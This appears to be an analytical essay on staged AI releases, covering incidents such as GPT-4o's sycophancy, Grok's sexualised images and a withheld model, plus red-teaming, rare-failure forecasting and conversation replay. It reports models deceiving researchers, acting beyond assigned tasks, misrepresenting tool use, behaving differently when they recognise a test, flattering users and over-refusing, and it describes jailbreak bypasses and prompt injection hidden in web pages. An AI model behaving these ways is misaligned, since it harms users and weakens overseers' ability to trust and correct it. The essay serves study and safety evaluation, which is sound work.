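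To test its own vaccine, Merck then ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. That was enough because the trial only had to show, at 95% confidence, that the vaccine did not multiply the risk by more than ten. Merck also knew which illness to look for and when it was likely to appear, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. The two groups had a similar risk, but the trial was too small to detect the increase that later studies found. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that these studies, from several countries, found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for this vaccine and a rival.

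A staged release could supply a comparison group with fairly little effort. If the developer picks its first users at random from a waiting list, the people still waiting will resemble them, and the developer can ask both groups the same questions. Comparing users of the new model with users of the old one would be easier, but it would show only whether the new model is worse, not how much harm either one does. The European Medicines Agency makes the same point about trials that compare a new drug with an existing one.

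### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that every user runs the same constant risk, independently of everyone else. They also ignore how long each person uses the model. A thousand people using a model for four weeks and 77 people using it for a year both give about 4,000 weeks of use, but only the longer trial can reveal a harm that takes six months to develop. The drug guideline therefore calls for at least 100 patients to take a drug for a full year, although finding no cases of a harm among 100 patients rules out only rates above 3%.

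Slow harms are also hard to report because they may not happen on any particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, says it probably undercounts dependency and subtle persuasion for this reason. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) likewise says incident databases are likely to miss harms that accumulate.

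A sudden harm can also go unrecorded if nobody has a category for it. Officials could search for intussusception because it had a name and a clear definition. A complaint form that offers only "offensive" and "inaccurate" has no place for a new kind of harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the vast majority of AI deployments lie outside any incident-reporting framework. For harms that go unrecorded in these ways, r may be close to zero, so adding users produces more injuries but almost no reports.

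First users may also differ from later ones in their risk and their readiness to report. Potts and Sudhof, in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least skilled users', or roughly 38 visible failures per 100 conversations compared with three. If a developer starts with enthusiasts and then admits the public, complaints per user may fall simply because the new users don't notice failures. Li and colleagues can correct their limit for differences between testers' tasks and later users' tasks, but only if the developer knows what those differences are.

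Repeated use by the same people also helps reveal rare harms, but only some kinds. If 1,000 people each use a model 50 times, and one use in 100,000 causes an injury at random, the chance of at least one injury is 39%. But if the model injures only people with a particular vulnerability, and one person in 100,000 has it, the chance that the group includes such a person is 1%, however often its members use the model. The developer may not know beforehand which kind of harm to expect.

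*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures after release by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. It calls this a first approximation, which does not model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour. A first stage can be especially misleading about harm from adversaries, because vetting keeps many of them out and the rest may prefer to wait for a wider release. Hiding malicious instructions in web pages is hardly worth the effort when 1,000 people use an AI browser extension, but it may be when millions do, in which case the risk to each user rises as access widens.

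Finally, all users of a hosted model may receive the same faulty update at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an update that injures one user in 1,000. The average risk is one in 100,000 a year, as in the earlier example, but among a million users there would be no injuries in most years and about 1,000 in one year out of a hundred. If the developer tried each update on 1,000 people first, a faulty one would injure about one of them. At a 10% reporting rate, though, the developer would have only about a 10% chance of hearing of the fault before sending the update to everybody. With 30,000 people the chance would be 95%, but about thirty of them would be injured.

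## What have first users revealed, and at what cost to them?

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot's default model, GPT-4o, sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the mistake. Those accounts and later reporting from inside the company explain how a fault could pass a small trial and then be obvious to the public within a weekend.

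### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings can favor sycophancy because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

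OpenAI had several chances to catch this. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before anyone uses it, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences and patterns of use suggested they liked it. OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

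For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users, and the winning version, known internally as HH, made people more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

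OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring approval and use, and flattery can raise both. More participants would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The results were also averages, so serious harm to a few users would hardly have changed them if the update had pleased most people.

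The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Users started complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

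Those first users had little warning. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it properly, and it put too little detail in the release notes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but it gave no count of people harmed.

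OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of the two accounts, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second account went further and changed the launch review:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative.
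- Sycophancy tests become part of the review, and the impressions of expert testers count for more.
- In some cases OpenAI will add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The alpha phase most directly addresses what went wrong in the trial, because volunteers can report in writing that the model has started flattering users. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was good or just flattering. But OpenAI promised the phase only for "some cases", and it will decide which ones.

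### A slower harm

After OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March called GG, according to employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GG had made gains in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But Altman had already admitted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says instead that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024, and OpenAI wrote only that it had restored an earlier one. If the employees are right, the rollback returned users to a model that was also too sycophantic, though less so than HH.

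Signs of something more serious had been appearing since March, when Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Only a very small share of cases reached the company.

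The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a Toronto recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

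These cases span the spring and summer, so the April update, which lasted only a few days, cannot explain them all. Case histories also cannot establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but they do show that users suffered severe harm while the company was not measuring it. OpenAI's main correction was GPT-5, a less validating model that became the default in August, about five months after the emails.

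OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In 2020 its staff saw people become dependent on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. But OpenAI had not established how common or severe such harm would be among hundreds of millions of people.

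### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people are in more than one group.

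To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and looked for those signs in real conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company used a statistical sample taken after GPT-5's release. OpenAI warned that the figures might change substantially as its methods improved. When a condition is rare, a detector that catches most real cases will usually also flag many people who do not have it.

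Suppose, for illustration, that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 real cases and about 300 false ones. That is 0.07% of users, but more than four in ten of those flagged are false alarms, and 100 real cases are missed. Another detector could flag the same 0.07% with few false alarms but many more missed cases, so readers cannot tell from the published share alone which is closer to the truth.

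Even a perfect count would measure how common these signs are among users, not how ChatGPT affected them. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use chatbots as other people do, and some may turn to one because they are unwell. Without a comparison group, the estimates cannot separate distress that ChatGPT caused from distress that users already had. OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so the estimates cannot show whether distress rose in the spring.

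The figures don't prove safety either. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That is a different quantity from the share of people who show signs in one week's conversations, so both numbers could be right. The larger number is a better guide to how many people a sycophantic model might affect.

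OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run a study closer to a trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This suggests that heavy use may be harmful, but lonely or troubled people may also choose to talk to a chatbot for longer.

The evidence about the model's answers is firmer than the evidence about its users. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although pairs of experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A separate comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also favoured GPT-5, but the model still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

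OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a newer figure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past conversations with the previous model, then used software to label the results. OpenAI forecast that the share of replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It ran both models on past conversations in the same way, so the difference probably reflects the models and not a change in who was using them. In that respect the forecast is better evidence than the October estimates. But it measures bad replies, not people in distress, so it does not show whether the 0.07% has risen or fallen.

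### Bing's long conversations

Long conversations had caused trouble for Microsoft two years before the GPT-4o update. In February 2023, it opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, describes a select group of testers in more than 169 countries but does not give their number. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* adds that millions more were on the waiting list.

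Testers gave a thumbs-up to 71% of the AI-powered answers. But Microsoft found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. It made threatening comments to some people and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep afterwards. Users also caught the chatbot getting financial calculations and basic questions about the current year wrong, according to Fortune (2023).

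Within about two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*). It soon raised the limit to six and let people choose a more precise or more creative tone. The cap kept people away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved, without repairing the model. Microsoft could impose the cap quickly because it hosted the service.

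Microsoft argued that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab". For this fault, the argument is only half convincing, because any tester, or a simple program, could have asked the chatbot 15 questions in a row. But Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for company and entertainment, and so would want conversations that long. Once the preview had shown this, Microsoft could have tested long conversations before later releases. OpenAI could have learned the same lesson, since its staff discussed the episode at the time, well before the company acknowledged in 2025 that its own safeguards weakened in long conversations.

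### Grok and the people in the pictures

Unlike Bing's testers, who had asked to join, most of the people Grok harmed had not agreed to take part. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users of X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot with requests to undress or pose women and children in other people's photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

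Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, used a random sample of 20,000 images and a broader definition that included men and children, and put the number of sexualised images at just over three million.

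The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could put the true total about a fifth higher or lower. Both teams classified what the pictures showed, so their estimates do not establish how many depicted a real person who had not consented. But some victims complained publicly. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January, demanding that Grok delete her picture.

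Outsiders also measured the problem while it was happening. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on the same day as that complaint, analysed 20,000 images from the last week of December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.

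X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, eight days after Musk's post. The following week it said that Grok's account on X would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

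This is hard to defend as exploration, because the kind of harm was already well known. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual images hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. xAI had also given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, as TechSpot reported. The scale was new, because Grok was easy to use and part of a large social network, but a trial with a few thousand people could have revealed what they would ask for. X reversed the order of a staged release by offering the feature widely and narrowing access once the harm was public.

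### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI caught a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had access to it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model, planned for launch in October, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorised behaviour.

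OpenAI had recently tightened controls on the internal stage of its releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), written for the previous model, describes an initial period of restricted use inside the company, and software that monitors the model's work and alerts staff who can stop it. OpenAI wrote that its experience with internal use had shaped the safeguards for customers, including a similar monitoring system, but it did not list the incidents it had learned from.

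OpenAI had some warning before it released GPT-5.6, when it found in tests that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models were not getting steadily worse, and OpenAI could not have known from earlier models alone how GPT-6.1 would behave.

The decision shows that a narrow stage can stop a release that is only weeks away. But the users in this stage were employees, as were the first users of Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic, so the decision is not evidence that developers need customers to find such faults. Internal use can also harm bystanders. The week before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

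### Exposure and speed

The GPT-4o update and the slower harm from ChatGPT have separate columns in the table because OpenAI took days to correct the first and months to correct the second.

| | Bing, 2023 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | ChatGPT and distress, 2025 | Grok, 2025–26 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown beforehand | Behaviour in long chats | Degree of sycophancy | Frequency and severity of crises | Scale of misuse | Whether it would keep to its tasks |
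| People with access | Undisclosed number in over 169 countries | About 500 million a week | 500 to 800 million a week | Users of X | OpenAI staff |
| Who noticed | Testers and journalists | Some expert testers, then users | Users who emailed, then journalists | Victims and outside researchers | OpenAI's researchers |
| First main correction | Within about two weeks | About three days | About five months after the emails | Eight days after Musk's post | Before release |
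| Documented harm | Disturbing conversations, wrong answers | Flattery, bad advice | Nearly 50 crises, including three deaths | Millions of sexualised images | None to customers |
| Earlier warning | None in Microsoft's account | Expert testers | Replika in 2020, emails in March | "Spicy Mode" | Tests of GPT-5.6 |

Only the releases of Bing and GPT-6.1 Astra went as staged release is meant to, with a limited group encountering the fault and the developer acting before everyone else had the product. OpenAI acted on the GPT-4o update only after its full release, although a few of its own testers had sensed the problem. People outside the companies supplied much of the evidence about Grok and about the crises among ChatGPT users.

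Audience size does not explain the differences in speed, since hundreds of millions of people had access to ChatGPT during both of its failures. A user could recognise absurd flattery in a single answer and post a screenshot of it. But a person who was slowly losing touch with reality often thought the conversations were wonderful, and the emails that reached Altman in March were full of praise.

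Measures of popularity were also misleading in every case where the public had access. Bing had 71% approval, and HH won its trial. On 6 January, in the middle of the Grok episode, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. These measures are quick and easy to collect, so developers will be tempted to use them to decide whether to widen access. OpenAI still had reason to care about them after the GPT-4o update. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

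### The cases nobody hears about

These releases are a poor sample for estimating how often staging works, because most of them became known by going wrong in public. When a first stage works well, a few people report a fault, the developer fixes it and there may be no news story. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who test each new Claude model for some days before the public gets it, partly to find where it breaks. Such a group may have prevented many harms, but a company's account of its own launch is likely to favour cases that flatter the company.

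Failures can also go unrecorded. Researchers could count the images that Grok posted publicly, but they had no such record of what people made in the private app. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch complains in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into such images. The count of nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users includes only those that reporters found, so it would miss a person who recovered quietly or whose family never read the conversations.

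The companies also control much of the evidence about their own decisions. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, but it appeared after users had made the fault undeniable, and employees later disputed part of it. Some of those employees spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people tried HH before the company decided to release it to everyone.

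## Can red-teaming and other tests replace first users?

Tests can find many of the faults that first users would otherwise meet, especially those that appear in a single answer and somebody has thought to look for. They are much worse at finding harms that develop over months, depend on a person's circumstances, or affect people outside the conversation. Besides red-teaming, developers can forecast rare failures from small samples, replay old conversations through a new model, simulate users, or have their own employees use the model first.

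### What testers and users each bring

A red-teamer imagines a failure and tries to produce it, usually by posing as an attacker and usually within a few hours. This is an efficient way to look for deliberate misuse. If only one user in 100,000 would ever ask a model for help with a poison, a first stage of 1,000 users would almost certainly not reveal that the model provides it, but a red-teamer can check right away.

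First users use a model for whatever they need that day rather than following a test plan, and some come back every day for months. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for the failures that result. AI models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

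In one of them, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and lost all of it. A third waited hours for work that ChatGPT said it would do in the background but could not. None of these users was attacking the model. A red-teamer could have tested any of these requests, but only after thinking of it.

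The method starts from users who become unhappy, so it misses those who enjoy being flattered. The people who wrote to Sam Altman full of praise for ChatGPT gave no sign of unhappiness either. The method can also miss harm to bystanders. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation, in what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", only because the message mentioned distress that looked like the user's own.

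### The red-teaming of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated red-teaming that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. OpenAI used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards across many requests and settings. It also used outside experts, because creative people might try things that its automated attackers would not.

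Outsiders spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that they did this through a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts all the red-teaming at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms.

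These figures measure effort, and we can infer little from the number of chip-hours about how many different attacks the software tried. The absence of a universal jailbreak is more informative. If we treat each hour of the bounty as an independent attempt, we can use the rule of three to exclude, at 95% confidence, a success rate above one in about 333 hours. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 1,000 of them each spent ten hours attacking it, with the same skill as the bounty hunters, up to 30 successes would be consistent with the bounty result.

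Real attackers learn from one another and from their own failures, so hours of attack are not independent and the true number could be higher or lower. The tests do show that a universal jailbreak was hard to find for skilled people with a reason to find one. Anthropic reached about the same conclusion in its safety report on the model, calling it "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break the cybersecurity safeguards. It also expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and relied on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks.

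### The bypass reported after launch

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US government order over the Amazon researchers' bypass. The company immediately said the technique was narrow. After two weeks of review, it classed the bypass as minor, which is less serious than narrow in its scheme.

The classification of jailbreaks depends on how Anthropic sets its filters. The filters block dangerous requests and also some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request from this margin past the filters. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work. Fable 5 had produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5,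 could produce the same one.

This is good evidence that the bypass did little harm, because outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models. US government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic was judging its own product, using categories it had defined. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published after restoring the model gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, so the same jailbreak can be rated severe one year and trivial a few years later, once other models have caught up.

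The bypass is consistent with the red-teaming result, since nobody claimed that the bypass was universal. Security researchers at a company in Project Glasswing found it while doing much the same work as a red team, so it is not evidence that ordinary users find what testers miss. Anthropic could have had more such researchers test the safeguards before launch, and it has since promised government testers earlier access. Kovacs reported a separate claim by a lone researcher in the same week. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

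Ordinary users did quickly reveal a different fault in the filters, which blocked too much. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had warned of overblocking, but many users complained. An attack test measures how often bad requests succeed, so an overcautious filter can score very well on it.

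### Looking for risks that nobody has named

A developer can ask red-teamers to explore a model freely and report anything worrying, including kinds of harm that nobody has listed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether developers commit to this. They scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

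All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming. A score of 10% means that the policy barely mentions the idea. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for emerging ones. No company described a process for finding new categories of risk. Nine monitored between two and four areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most did not explain why they had left others out. No company scored above 10% on using red-teamers' findings to update its account of how harm could happen.

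Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written commitments, not their practice, so a company that searches for unknown faults without promising to would score badly. Such a score could miss OpenAI's work on ordinary conversations, for example. The low scores still matter to early users, because if a company has not promised to look for unfamiliar harms before release, outsiders have little basis for assuming that it did, and its customers may be the first to look.

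### Forecasting rare failures

Even a failure that testers know to look for can be too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by a team mostly from Anthropic, tries to predict such failures from a test where they do not occur. The method relies on the variation in a model's answers. A request that the model usually refuses might get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. The team calls this chance the request's elicitation probability, and can measure it even when every answer in an ordinary test was safe.

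The method has three steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests and estimate the elicitation probability of each one, either by asking many times or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular answer.
2. Take the ten most dangerous requests and fit a curve to how the danger rises towards the top of the sample.
3. Extend the curve to estimate how dangerous the worst request will be among many more requests.

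The curve comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the danger of the worst request among n. The method assumes that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten most dangerous requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.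 A test of 1,000 requests could thus indicate a serious weakness without producing any dangerous answers.

The team tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

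The team also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all the requests, which can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, though it may be enough to decide whether to delay a release. A greater problem is that the test requests must come from the same population as the later ones. The team did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. It also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Someone also has to define the bad behaviour in advance so that software can recognise it. The method can therefore estimate how often a known kind of harm will occur, but it cannot discover a new kind.

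Forecasting could also make a small first stage more useful. The team suggests monitoring the highest elicitation probability during a release to estimate how much longer the release can continue at low risk. This would warn the developer before the first injury, whereas complaints arrive only afterwards.

### Replaying old conversations

The requests in that experiment were artificial. OpenAI can replay real requests from past conversations without sending the new model's answers to anyone, as it did for its mental health forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on a much wider range of faults. Their software searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds.

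Suppose a fault affects one reply in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 conversations would reveal about ten cases without giving any user a bad answer. To learn as much from a live release, the developer would have to give about ten people a bad answer and then hear about it from them or find it in the logs.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For one of them, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. Where a rate later changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven of those 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts,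 so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7.

Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories and had no advantage overall. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. But replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

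The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because OpenAI can fix its test system more easily than it can predict how people will behave.

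Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replay can reveal new faults. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later analysis showed that replay would have exposed it before release. But this is only one fault, a fairly common one, and the people who found it through replay already knew it existed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how it will treat users. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's underlying model reasoned about evaluation or grading at significant rates, and not always openly.

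Replay reduces this problem because the conversations are real. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, often because they looked like exams or asked for a file with a telltale name. Williams and colleagues also looked for reasoning about oversight in the model's working notes. They found it in about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations, and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

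Red-teaming for jailbreaks suffers less from this problem. If an attacker extracts a dangerous answer, the weakness is real whether or not the model recognised the test. A clean result is doubtful if the model may have recognised the test, particularly when the question is whether it would do something harmful on its own initiative.

### Limits of replay

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If 800 million people each sent ChatGPT one message a week, a failure at that rate would happen 4,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other tests that seek out such failures.

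Replay also stops after one reply. It can show how a new model responds late in a long conversation, but the earlier replies came from the old model. Replay might well have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which was obvious from single answers, if the software had checked for flattery. But it could not have shown how months of such answers affect a person.

Replay spares users the new model's mistakes, but it still depends on earlier users. OpenAI could replay only conversations that people had already had with the old model, and some of those people had received bad answers. It used conversations only from people whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects.

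Outside researchers can get some of the benefit from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to publication. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI notes that conversations this old may not reveal current failures.

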